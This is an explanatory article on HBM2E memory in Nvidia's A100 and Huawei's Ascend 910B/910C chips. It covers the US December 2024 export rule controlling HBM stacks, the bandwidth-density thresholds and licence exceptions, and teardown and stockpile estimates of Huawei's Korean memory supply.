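# HBM2E memory in Nvidia's A100 and Huawei's Ascend chips, and the US controls on exporting it to China

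## What HBM2E is and what it does in the A100 and the Ascend 910

HBM2E is a type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in many AI chips of the early 2020s. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking several thin dies (single pieces of silicon) of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. They place the stack directly beside the processor, with a very wide connection between the two. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States have sold HBM2E. Nvidia used it in the larger version of its A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, and Huawei used it in the Ascend 910B and 910C, the best-known Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's products. Huawei depended on Samsung and SK hynix for its stacks, and the United States has restricted sales of HBM2E stacks to China since December 2024.

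### How a stack works

Micron's *Integrating and Operating HBM2E Memory*, a technical brief from April 2021, describes an HBM2E stack as four or eight DRAM dies on top of a base die, which handles traffic between the memory and the processor. The layers are connected by through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical copper connections that pass through each thinned die. Each layer has about 5,000 TSVs, for signals, power and ground. The stack measures at most 11 by 10 millimetres and has 6,303 solder bumps on its underside. These attach it to a silicon interposer, a flat piece of silicon with very fine wiring that lies under both the memory and the logic die, which does the computing.

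The reason for going to this trouble is the number of wires. An ordinary circuit board has room for only about 384 data lines per processor, according to Micron. With so few lines, the only way to move more data is to run each one faster, which costs power. GDDR6, the memory on graphics cards, takes that route, with 32 data lines per device at up to 16 gigabits per second each. An HBM2E stack has 1,024 data lines and runs each at a leisurely 3.2 gigabits per second. Bandwidth, the amount of data that can move per second, follows from the two numbers:

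bandwidth in GB/s = data lines × speed per line in Gb/s ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. For HBM2E, the result is 1,024 × 3.2 ÷ 8 = 409.6 GB/s, usually rounded to 410. For a GDDR6 device, it is 64 GB/s.

Adding DRAM dies to a stack raises its capacity but not its bandwidth. A four-high stack holds 8 GB and an eight-high stack holds 16 GB, but both transfer data over 1,024 lines.

A stack is also a separate product. The memory maker tests and ships it, and a packaging company then solders it onto the interposer beside another company's logic die. So a chip designer can buy stacks in advance and store them, and a government can restrict them separately from the chips they go into. Once a stack is soldered to a silicon interposer, nobody can replace it the way a technician can replace a faulty memory device on a circuit board. One bad joint could mean throwing away the logic die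 and all the stacks around it, so Micron builds in spare lines that can take over from broken ones.

### Why language models need the bandwidth

A language model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers set during training. When someone sends it a prompt, the chip first processes all the words of the prompt together, a stage called prefill. It then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a stage called decode. The chip uses each weight it reads from memory for many tokens at once during prefill, but for only one token per user during decode before it has to read the weight again. According to an analysis of Huawei's chips by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing for AI, the chip must also keep re-reading the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far.

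Huawei's xDeepServe team also describes prefill as compute-bound and decode as memory-bound in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), and runs the two on separate groups of chips for that reason. Prefill runs on a mix of 910B and 910C chips, while decode runs only on the 910C, which the team says it chose for its faster links between chips.

### The standard and the products

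JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, defined this memory in successive revisions of a document called JESD235. Revision B, announced on 17 December 2018, raised the bandwidth of a stack to 307 GB/s and allowed capacities of up to 24 GB (JEDEC, 2018). Each line ran at 2.4 Gb/s, and the capacity rose because the revision allowed up to twelve DRAM dies per stack instead of eight (Shilov, *JEDEC Updates HBM Spec to Boost Capacity & Performance*, 2018). Revision C, dated January 2020 in JEDEC's catalogue (*High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM*, 2020), increased the speed per line to 3.2 Gb/s, which raised the bandwidth to 410 GB/s, and left the maximum capacity at 24 GB (AnandTech, *JEDEC Updates HBM2 Memory Standard To 3.2 Gbps*).

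Samsung announced a 16 GB stack at 3.2 Gb/s under the name HBM2E in March 2019, ten months before JEDEC updated its standard to match. SK hynix announced a 3.6 Gb/s stack that August and began mass production in July 2020. Its bandwidth of 460 GB/s exceeds what revision C of the standard specifies. Micron stayed at 3.2 Gb/s. All three companies offered eight-high stacks of 16 GB, less than the standard allowed, and Micron still listed twelve layers as a plan in 2021. "HBM2E" in a specification therefore usually means 16 GB and 400 to 460 GB/s per stack.

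### What is in the A100

Only the 80 GB version of the A100 uses HBM2E, though people often write that the A100 uses it without naming a version. The July datasheet from Nvidia (2020) lists a single memory option, 40 GB of HBM2 at 1.6 TB/s. Nvidia introduced the 80 GB model later that year with "HBM2e" and a bandwidth of 2,039 GB/s, compared with 1,555 GB/s for the original. A later Nvidia datasheet lists HBM2 for the 40 GB version and HBM2E for the 80 GB version, for both the plug-in card and the module for larger servers.

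Both versions of the A100 have a memory connection 5,120 bits wide, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces A100 80GB*. That is five stacks of 1,024 bits each. The 40 GB version therefore has 8 GB per stack and a bandwidth of 311 GB/s per stack, slightly above revision B of the standard. The 80 GB version has 16 GB and 408 GB/s per stack, and that bandwidth almost exactly matches revision C. Peak computing power was the same in both. Nvidia changed the memory and sold the result as a better chip, which suggests that memory was the bottleneck.

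### What is in the Ascend chips

Huawei made the same change of memory between two chips with similar names. The first Ascend 910, from 2019, used HBM2, and the 910B, a later design, uses HBM2E. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, worked out the 910B's details from Huawei's technical documents and the manuals of servers that contain the chips. Three of the four models, the B1, B2 and B3, have 64 GB of memory and 1,600 GB/s of bandwidth, which is consistent with four stacks of 16 GB at 400 GB/s each. The fourth, the B4, has 32 GB and 800 GB/s and appears to have only two stacks. Assuming four stacks per 910B would therefore probably overcount the stacks in any group of chips that includes B4s.

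The 910C joins two logic dies in one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on Huawei's machine with 384 of these chips, reports that the two dies share eight memory stacks. (It calls the chip "Ascend 910", but the xDeepServe team identifies the chips in the same machine as the 910C.) Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, which covers the plans Huawei presented in September 2025, gives totals of 128 GB of memory and 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth. Divided among eight stacks, that is 16 GB and 400 GB/s each, the same as in the 910B.

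| Chip | Memory | Stacks | Capacity | Bandwidth | Per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 40 GB | HBM2 | 5 | 40 GB | 1,555 GB/s | 311 GB/s |
| A100 80 GB | HBM2E | 5 | 80 GB | 2,039 GB/s | 408 GB/s |
| Ascend 910 (2019) | HBM2 | 4 | 32 GB | 1,228 GB/s | 307 GB/s |
| Ascend 910B1 to B3 | HBM2E | 4 | 64 GB | 1,600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Ascend 910B4 | HBM2E | 2 | 32 GB | 800 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Ascend 910C | HBM2E | 8 | 128 GB | 3,200 GB/s | 400 GB/s |

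The division rules out HBM2 at its standard speeds, which stop at 307 GB/s per stack, but it can't rule out a newer generation running below its rated speed. The evidence for the 910B is better because CSET found HBM2E named in Huawei's documentation. For the 910C, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists eight HBM2E modules, but its description of the chip begins with "apparently", and the site admits that it had earlier mistaken the 910C for a chip with one compute die. Physical inspection of the chips is a stronger test.

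The 910C that Huawei deployed in 2025 was a double-sized chip with twice the memory of a standard 910B. CSET had earlier concluded that Huawei had cut the 910C back to the level of the 910B, because Huawei's documents first gave the top model 50 cores and later only 24. The paper on the CloudMatrix384 counts 24 matrix cores on each of the chip's two dies, so the 24 in the earlier documents may have been a figure for one die.

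### Reading a model once

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, so 70 GB in all. It does not fit on the 40 GB A100. It fits on the 80 GB version with 10 GB left over for the KV cache, and on a 910C with 58 GB left over. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 GB:

- A100 80 GB: 70 ÷ 2,039 ≈ 0.034 seconds, so at most about 29 tokens per second
- Ascend 910C: 70 ÷ 3,200 ≈ 0.022 seconds, so at most about 46 tokens per second

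The calculation for the 910C assumes that the work divides evenly between its two dies.

Computing with the weights takes far less time than reading them. Each weight needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or 140 billion operations in total, and the A100 can do 312 trillion per second at 16-bit precision. The arithmetic therefore takes 0.45 milliseconds, compared with 34 milliseconds for the reading. With a single user, the chip's arithmetic units are idle about 99 percent of the time.

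Operators get around this by serving many users together, so that one pass through the weights produces a token for each of them. On these peak figures the A100's arithmetic would take as long as its reading at around 76 simultaneous users. For the 910C, with about 800 trillion operations per second, the number is 125. The real crossover is messier because every user has a separate KV cache, which takes up space and needs reading too. Bigger batches also make each user wait longer. In the tests on DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, that *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports, a batch of 8 requests per chip gave 538 tokens per second with about 15 milliseconds between tokens. A batch of 96 gave 1,943 tokens per second, but the gap rose to 49 milliseconds. (Those tests spread the model over 160 chips, so communication between chips is part of the delay.)

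Chips also fall somewhat short of their peak bandwidth. The same paper measured the model's attention step, which reads the KV cache, when memory bandwidth was the limit. An Ascend die achieved 84.1 percent of its theoretical bandwidth, compared with 89.6 percent for Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. If the 910C also read the weights at 84.1 percent of its peak bandwidth, it would need 26 milliseconds for the 70 GB model instead of 22. Huawei was testing its own chip, but the result is believable because it shows the chip doing worse than Nvidia's on this measure. It suggests that most of the specified bandwidth is usable in practice.

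Slower memory would greatly slow decode but have little effect on large matrix multiplications like those that dominate prefill. In such multiplications, an Ascend die drew only 195 to 327 GB/s from memory while its arithmetic units ran at 77 to 83 percent of their peak. One die's half of the 910C's bandwidth is 1,600 GB/s, so the multiplications used about a fifth of it at most.

### Where HBM2E stands in 2026

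JEDEC's next standard, HBM3, doubled the speed per line of the HBM2 generation, as AleksandarK reported in *JEDEC Publishes HBM3 Update to High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Standard*. HBM3E made the same 1,024 lines faster still, and HBM4 doubled their number. Nvidia's B200 has eight stacks, like the 910C, but they are HBM3E and give it 192 GB of memory and 8 TB/s of bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware. It could read the 70 GB model in under 9 milliseconds. Huawei is also moving away from HBM2E. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) announced memory of the company's own design for the Ascend 950 series.

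Nvidia's output in 2026 is mainly Blackwell Ultra, which uses HBM3E, and its successor Rubin, which uses HBM4. HBM2E is two generations behind HBM3E and three behind HBM4.

| Generation | Data lines | Speed per line | Bandwidth per stack | Usual capacity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.2–3.6 Gb/s | 410–460 GB/s | 16 GB | A100 80 GB, Ascend 910C |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | up to 6.4 Gb/s | up to 819 GB/s | 16–24 GB | Nvidia H100 |
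| HBM3E | 1,024 | about 8–9.8 Gb/s | about 1.0–1.25 TB/s | 24–36 GB | Nvidia B200, B300 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8 Gb/s or more | 2 TB/s or more | 36 GB | Nvidia Rubin |

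## What the US rule of December 2024 controls

Before December 2024, US export law treated Huawei differently from other Chinese buyers of HBM. In 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department body that writes and enforces export controls, put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of organisations that suppliers need a licence to sell to. In 2020 it extended the requirement to chips made abroad with US technology, software or tools. Samsung and SK hynix both use American tools, so they then needed a licence to supply Huawei, but they could still sell HBM without one to any Chinese company that was not on the list.

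The controls of October 2022 and October 2023 covered finished AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips, but not memory stacks sold separately. BIS added these stacks in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which also tightened controls on the tools for making HBM. BIS argued that a fast processor is wasted without memory to match, and that Chinese AI chips "rely upon imported HBM". Cutting off the imports would slow China's attempt to make its own AI chips.

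### The threshold

The rule added an entry, 3A090.c, to the list of goods that US export controls cover. The entry applies to memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per square millimetre:

density = bandwidth of the stack in GB/s ÷ area of the stack in mm²

The entry applies whether or not the memory follows a JEDEC standard, so a Chinese or Korean company could not avoid it by giving a stack a non-standard design and another name.

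BIS says it limited bandwidth density, which is bandwidth per unit area, so that the control would still apply if a chip used more, smaller stacks "at little additional cost". A limit on bandwidth alone would have been simpler but easy to get around. If BIS had controlled every stack above 300 GB/s, a memory maker could have sold stacks with half the area and half the data lines, each providing 205 GB/s, and a chip designer could have used sixteen of them instead of eight full-size stacks. Halving a stack in this way doesn't change its bandwidth density, so the smaller stack is still over the density limit.

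HBM also has a higher bandwidth density than ordinary memory. A GDDR6 device provides 64 GB/s from a package of about 14 by 12 millimetres, or about 0.4 GB/s per mm². Even a much faster graphics memory would stay well below 2 GB/s per mm².

### Where HBM2 and HBM2E fall

At Micron's maximum size of 110 mm² and the standard bandwidth of 409.6 GB/s, an HBM2E stack has a bandwidth density of 3.7 GB/s per mm². HBM2 stacks were smaller, usually about 7.75 by 11.87 mm, or 92 mm². Early ones ran at 256 GB/s and later ones at 307 GB/s.

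Stacks above 2 GB/s per mm² need a licence, and only those below 3.3 GB/s per mm² can qualify for an exception.

| Stack | Bandwidth | Area | Density | Controlled (above 2)? | Can use the exception (below 3.3)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2, early | 256 GB/s | 92 mm² | 2.8 | Yes | Yes |
| HBM2, later | 307 GB/s | 92 mm² | 3.3 (3.34) | Yes | Narrowly not |
| HBM2E as used in the Ascend 910B and 910C | 400 GB/s | 110 mm² | 3.6 | Yes | No |
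| HBM2E, standard | 410 GB/s | 110 mm² | 3.7 | Yes | No |
| HBM2E, SK hynix's fastest | 460 GB/s | 110 mm² | 4.2 | Yes | No |

The result for later HBM2 could change with a difference of about a millimetre in packaging, because a 307 GB/s stack drops below 3.3 GB/s per mm² once its area exceeds 93 mm². The results for HBM2E are much more certain. A standard HBM2E stack would have to exceed 124 mm² to fall below 3.3 and 205 mm² to fall below 2, and Micron's figure of 110 mm² is already a maximum.

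The rule controls HBM2E, although people often claim that it controlled only memory "more advanced than HBM2E". HBM2E's bandwidth density, calculated from published sizes, is nearly twice the threshold, and BIS states that "All HBM stacks currently in production exceed this threshold." The 3.3 limit may have caused some of the confusion because it roughly divides older memory from newer, but HBM2E is on the stricter side of it.

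### How US law reaches Korean stacks

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools, including stacks made in South Korea. BIS placed 3A090.c under the version of this rule that already covered AI chips.

In practice this covers any stack from a modern factory. In a section of the same document on chipmaking equipment, BIS writes that US tools are so common in chip factories that exporters should presume at least one was used to make any given chip. The reasoning applies equally to memory. Samsung and SK hynix therefore need US permission whether or not South Korea has a similar law.

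The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but companies did not have to comply with the HBM controls until 31 December. For those four weeks, sales to Chinese firms not on the Entity List remained legal, and suppliers rushed to ship. Shipments already in transit on 6 January 2025 could be completed until 3 February, according to BIS's slides on the rule, *Revisions/Additions to* (2024).

### Who can get a licence

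A supplier needs a licence to send HBM, or the software and technical know-how behind it, to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers any change of end user within a country, so on paper a Chinese firm with spare stacks needs a US licence to pass them to another firm in China.

What happens to an application depends on where the recipient has its headquarters:

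- If the recipient and its ultimate parent are both based outside the restricted countries, BIS presumes approval. A European company with a factory in China would be an example.
- For everyone else, including every Chinese company, BIS presumes denial.

A supplier also needs a licence if it knows it is shipping HBM to a foreign branch of a company headquartered in China, wherever the branch is. For other buyers, the HBM control is narrower than the 2024 controls on AI chips, which also required licences for dozens of countries outside the arms-embargo group. BIS did not extend that requirement to HBM.

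Under a presumption of denial, BIS can still approve an application. But a supplier would have to persuade the agency that a sale to a Chinese chip designer does not help China make AI chips, which is what the control is meant to prevent.

### License Exception HBM

HBM goes into products other than AI accelerators, and BIS did not want to stop all of that trade. It therefore lets exporters ship some stacks without an individual licence, under conditions meant to ensure that the memory ends up in the chip it was sold for. The steps below follow the text of BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*.

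1. **The seller.** It must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a list of allied countries, with no ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. South Korea is on the list, so Samsung and SK hynix qualify along with Micron.
2. **The memory.** Its density must be below 3.3 GB/s per mm².
3. **The buyer.** The company that designed the chip must buy the stacks directly from the seller, and no other rule may prohibit it from receiving them. The Entity List therefore still shuts Huawei out.
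4. **The shipment.** The stacks must go straight to the site that will package them. Distributors are not allowed, and neither are intermediaries, apart from firms that the packaging site has hired for freight or customs. A site in China that also makes advanced chips is not allowed either.
5. **The check.** If the packaging company is American or from an allied or partner country, it must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer named in the sale. Any other packaging company must send the finished packages back to the seller. The seller counts the stacks in them and only then sends them on to the buyer.
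6. **The finished product.** It must stay below the performance limits for AI chips. There was a small exemption for packaging companies from the United States and partner countries.

The count has a tolerance of 1 percent. If Samsung sends 10,000 stacks to a Chinese packaging company and gets back chips that contain 9,880, the shortfall is 1.2 percent, and Samsung has to find out what happened to the 120 missing stacks before it releases the chips or sells more memory to the same designer. If it can't, it must report the gap to BIS within 60 days of discovering it. Packaging losses alone could cause such a gap, so a seller would presumably ask for the scrap, or at least for proof of it. In the 2024 rule, BIS expected about ten of these reports a year.

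HBM2E does not qualify for the exception because it fails at step 2. The exception is useful for early HBM2 and perhaps some later HBM2. A Chinese company that wanted HBM2E in 2025, even for a harmless product, needed an individual licence, and BIS's default was to refuse it.

### Memory that is already in a package

The control applies to stacks sold as separate products. It does not cover a package that combines HBM with a logic die if its main function is processing, though a stack on its own base die still counts as memory. BIS argued that once memory is inside a larger product, the controls on that product are enough.

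This makes sense for powerful chips, because the US also controls the chips themselves. The rules for AI chips use a score called total processing performance, roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. That is over 4,800, one of the limits for the most tightly controlled chips, so exporters needed a licence to send an A100 to China long before the US controlled its memory.

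Critics worry that exporters could use weak chips to get HBM2E into China. A small, cheap logic die surrounded by HBM2E would score far below the limits, and its main function would still be processing. The exclusion doesn't require the exporter to consider whether the die justifies the memory around it, so the package could go to China as an ordinary chip. The buyer could then heat it, remove the stacks and solder them beside an Ascend die. The CoAsia–Faraday shipments are the best-known suspected case. Removing soldered stacks intact is difficult, and some would be lost, but a buyer with no legal supply might accept losing many of them.

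The way BIS measures density leaves another loophole. When a stack is inside a package, exporters are supposed to divide its bandwidth by the area of the whole package. If that instruction is taken literally, a single HBM2E stack in a package of more than 205 mm², about 14.5 millimetres on a side, would fall below the threshold of 2 and need no licence under 3A090.c. The definition does not rule out such a product, though BIS might well treat it as an attempt at evasion.

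The exclusion has become more important because the policy on finished chips has changed. In January 2026 BIS (2026) began to review licences for certain AI chips for China case by case. According to a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), the change covers Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents, for which BIS had previously presumed denial. An H200 contains 141 GB of HBM3E. A Chinese company is therefore more likely to get permission to import HBM3E inside an Nvidia chip than to import a loose stack of the older HBM2E. This is more consistent with an aim of keeping memory away from Huawei and other Chinese chip designers than with an aim of limiting the memory China has, since an H200 competes with those designers' products.

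### What has changed since

The core of the rule has stayed in place. China asked for looser HBM controls in the 2025 trade talks, but in March 2026 the text of License Exception HBM was still the same as when BIS wrote it in December 2024. The entry was still in force in November 2026, when BIS issued a large new rule on advanced chips.

That rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mainly concerns foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Its new licence requirement for chips in such data centres leaves out 3A090.c, according to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The omission makes sense because a data centre cannot use loose memory stacks.

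The November rule also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. But Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which also brings Korean stacks under the controls. BIS also kept a licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips. The exception covers HBM, except when it is shipped to China or to Chinese companies elsewhere.

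The 2024 package included a temporary general licence that is no longer in the rules. Companies could use it without applying, and BIS issued it to give manufacturers time to adjust. Under the terms in force in February 2025, set out in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736—General Orders*, companies from outside the restricted countries could send HBM to their sites in China for assembly, testing and similar work, provided that the finished AI chips went to approved users elsewhere. If the memory went into a less sensitive product, such as consumer electronics, the product could be used anywhere. The licence was due to end on 31 December 2026.

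The HBM permission was already gone by 15 April 2026. In that day's version of BIS's *Part 736*, the paragraph that had contained it is blank and marked "Reserved". The probable cause is an old expiry date. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote that paragraph but made the changes effective only until 1 January 2026. In 2024, BIS added the HBM permission to the same paragraph with a later end date, apparently without extending the paragraph itself. The November 2026 rule did not restore the permission, since it made no changes to Part 736.

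Even while the permission was in force, on a strict reading it may not have covered HBM, the memory it was written for. BIS limited it to the licence requirements in one paragraph of the regulations, but the requirement for HBM is in a different one. The end of the permission makes little difference to Huawei, which could not use it anyway. Foreign companies that package chips in China are affected more, because they now have to apply for licences unless their memory is old enough for License Exception HBM, though they can expect approval.

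A separate change could make it harder for Huawei to buy through related companies. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to firms at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. It suspended the measure that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, the Entity List's restrictions do not apply to subsidiaries that are not themselves listed. The suspension matters less for HBM2E than for most goods, because 3A090.c requires a licence for every Chinese buyer, listed or not.

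## What teardowns and shipment estimates show about Huawei's memory supply

Most of what outsiders know about Huawei's memory supply comes from teardowns of its chips and estimates of how many memory stacks reached China before the US controls began. The teardowns provide strong evidence about a small number of chips. The shipment estimates cover the whole supply, but nearly all of them originate with one research firm.

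### The teardowns

TechInsights, a Canadian firm, dismantles chips and sells its findings. In October 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* reported that the firm had taken apart at least one of Huawei's top AI accelerators and found a 910B made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Observers had previously assumed that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made the 910B.

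The discovery left open how Huawei got the die. heise online's *Surprise* listed three possibilities: Huawei had stored dies bought before September 2020, when TSMC says it stopped supplying the company; TSMC was still making them, perhaps for a third party; or SMIC had copied TSMC's process so closely that its dies looked the same. TSMC then stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered chips identical to the one in the 910B, according to Reuters reporting summarised in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024). This made the third-party explanation more likely, though Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei.

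On 25 August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C, which it released to subscribers. Bloomberg reported the findings on 3 October. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC dies in "multiple samples" of the chip, along with an older type of HBM. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, identifies the memory as HBM2E from both Samsung and SK hynix. This agrees with the 16 GB and 400 GB/s per stack calculated from the 910C's specifications, and makes it very unlikely that the memory is a newer generation running below its rated speed.

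### What the companies replied

Accounts of TSMC's reply disagree about when it stopped production and shipments. According to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, TSMC said that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, rather than "a more recently manufactured die", and that production and shipments "have been halted since then". On this reading, TSMC stopped in October 2024. GMX quotes the same closing words after reporting that TSMC made the wafers before September 2020, so in its account "then" refers to 2020.

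The 2024 reading is much more likely because it fits the halt in shipments to Sophgo, which would make little sense if TSMC had stopped making the die four years earlier. GMX may have merged the reply with TSMC's long-standing position that it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

SK hynix replied that it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions. Samsung replied that it "continues to strictly comply" with export rules. Both replies could be true even though the companies' memory is in the 910C. Until December 2024, they could legally sell HBM to Chinese firms that were not on the Entity List, and neither reply covers what those firms did with it.

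### What a teardown can establish

A laboratory can usually identify the maker and type of a stack from the markings, dimensions and structure of its dies, and can sometimes narrow down when it was made. The date is useful because a stack that Samsung made in 2025 could not have come from a stockpile that Huawei built up in 2024. But a teardown cannot show which companies handled a stack on its way to Huawei, or whether they broke the law.

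Generalizing from a few chips to all of them is also hard. Bloomberg wrote that "at least some" of Huawei's processors contained the foreign parts. Even if TechInsights had found Korean memory in five out of five randomly chosen 910Cs, that sample alone would leave open the possibility that many others used different memory. If only 55 percent of all 910Cs had Korean memory, five out of five would still happen about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

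The better reason to think nearly all of it was Korean is that there was no alternative. No Chinese company was making HBM in volume in 2025, and none was in November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

### Thirteen million stacks

Almost everyone uses an estimate from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated that China had obtained 13 million HBM stacks. They estimated that Samsung had directly supplied 11.4 million of these, including 7 million in the four weeks between the announcement of the US rule and its compliance deadline. They argued that Samsung had failed to win orders from Western makers of AI chips, so it sold to Chinese customers who passed the memory on to Huawei.

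Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. This assumes Huawei gets every stack, puts them all into 910Cs and loses none in packaging.

Seven million stacks, with eight DRAM dies each, contain 56 million dies. Samsung could hardly have made that many in four weeks, since Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip. But it could have had many of them ready, because buyers and sellers had months to prepare. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes the Washington think tank CSIS as pointing out that Bloomberg had reported the planned controls in August 2024.

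The total also fits the number of logic dies. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimated in an earlier SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, that TSMC had made 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei. Each die normally goes with four memory stacks, whether it ends up in a 910B or a 910C, so using all the dies would take 11.6 million stacks. Because the total and the die count both come from SemiAnalysis, their agreement shows only that its numbers are consistent with each other.

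Drawing on different sources, CSIS reported in March 2025 that Huawei's internal assessment was that it had enough HBM for a full year of production. CSIS suggested that Huawei had bought much of this from Samsung, possibly through shell companies (summarised in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025)). SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs. With one stack in five lost in packaging, that output would need about 7 million stacks. The CSIS account therefore supports a stockpile of several million stacks, but not the specific figure of 13 million.

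There are reasons to be cautious about SemiAnalysis's claims. Its September article gives no source for the stack counts. The article argues for tighter controls, including putting CXMT on the Entity List, and a large stockpile bought just before a deadline supports the case for stricter enforcement. It also repeats the common mistake of saying that the December 2024 rule did not cover HBM2E. SemiAnalysis attributed all 13 million stacks to Huawei in April 2025 but to China as a whole in September, which may be a change of view or only of wording.

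Other publications have repeated the estimate without adding evidence for it. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, for example, gives the same count as SemiAnalysis, 7 million Samsung stacks, and values them at over $1 billion, or at least $143 each. The teardowns support the claim that Huawei had Korean HBM2E, and it is believable that Huawei had a large supply, but the 7 million figure could easily be off by a few million.

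### How much Huawei had left

Epoch AI used the 13 million stacks to work out how many 910Cs Huawei could still make after 2025. It assumed that 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It then subtracted the memory that Huawei had used in late 2024 and 2025, with an 80 percent packaging yield, meaning that one package in five fails and takes its memory with it:

- 300,000 910Bs × 4 stacks ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 million stacks
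- 610,000 910Cs × 8 stacks ÷ 0.8 = 6.1 million stacks

Together these chips used 7.6 million stacks, which leaves 2.8 million. At the same yield, that is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs (2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8).

This result is the difference between two large and uncertain numbers, so it moves a lot when either of them changes. The 80 percent share is an assumption. Epoch uses the same share for smuggled memory, on the grounds that Huawei accounts for about that much of China's output of AI computing power, but a company's share of chips produced in one year may differ from its share of memory bought in another. Changing only this number gives:

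| Huawei's share | Stacks received | Stacks left after 2025 | Further 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.8 million | 0.2 million | 20,000 |
| 70% | 9.1 million | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| 80% (Epoch AI) | 10.4 million | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
| 90% | 11.7 million | 4.1 million | 410,000 |
| 100% | 13.0 million | 5.4 million | 540,000 |

Each percentage point of Huawei's share of the stacks changes the estimate by 13,000 chips. If that share were below about 58 percent, Huawei would have used more stacks than it received. The bottom row follows SemiAnalysis's April 2025 wording, which attributed all the stacks to Huawei, and its result is nearly double Epoch's estimate.

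Raising the packaging yield from 80 to 90 percent, with Huawei's share held at 80 percent, also gives 410,000 chips. If China obtained only 11 million stacks, fewer than originally estimated, the total falls to 120,000. A smaller error comes from Epoch counting four stacks for every 910B, when the B4 model appears to have only two. If a third of the 910Bs were B4s, Huawei would have had enough memory for another 25,000 910Cs.

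### Alleged shipments after the rule

In April 2025 Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis alleged that Samsung's HBM2E was still reaching China. In their account, CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor for Greater China, supplied the stacks to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for others. Faraday had the packaging company SPIL combine them with a cheap logic die and shipped the packages to China, where buyers could remove the memory. SemiAnalysis suspected that the solder was deliberately weak and described the shipments as "technically allowed" under the rule's exclusion for packaged memory.

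The main public evidence was the monthly revenue that CoAsia and Faraday publish. SemiAnalysis pointed out that CoAsia's revenue had "exploded" in 2025, just after the controls took effect. In September, Patel and colleagues reported that revenue had returned to normal. They believed the trade had stopped because SemiAnalysis had exposed it, though they acknowledged that other smuggling might continue. The timing is suspicious, but a large legitimate order would cause the same rise and fall, and monthly totals don't show what a company sold or where the goods went.

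Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. Faraday's president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that recovering HBM by desoldering was "impossible". Samsung told Wccftech that it strictly complies with US export regulations.

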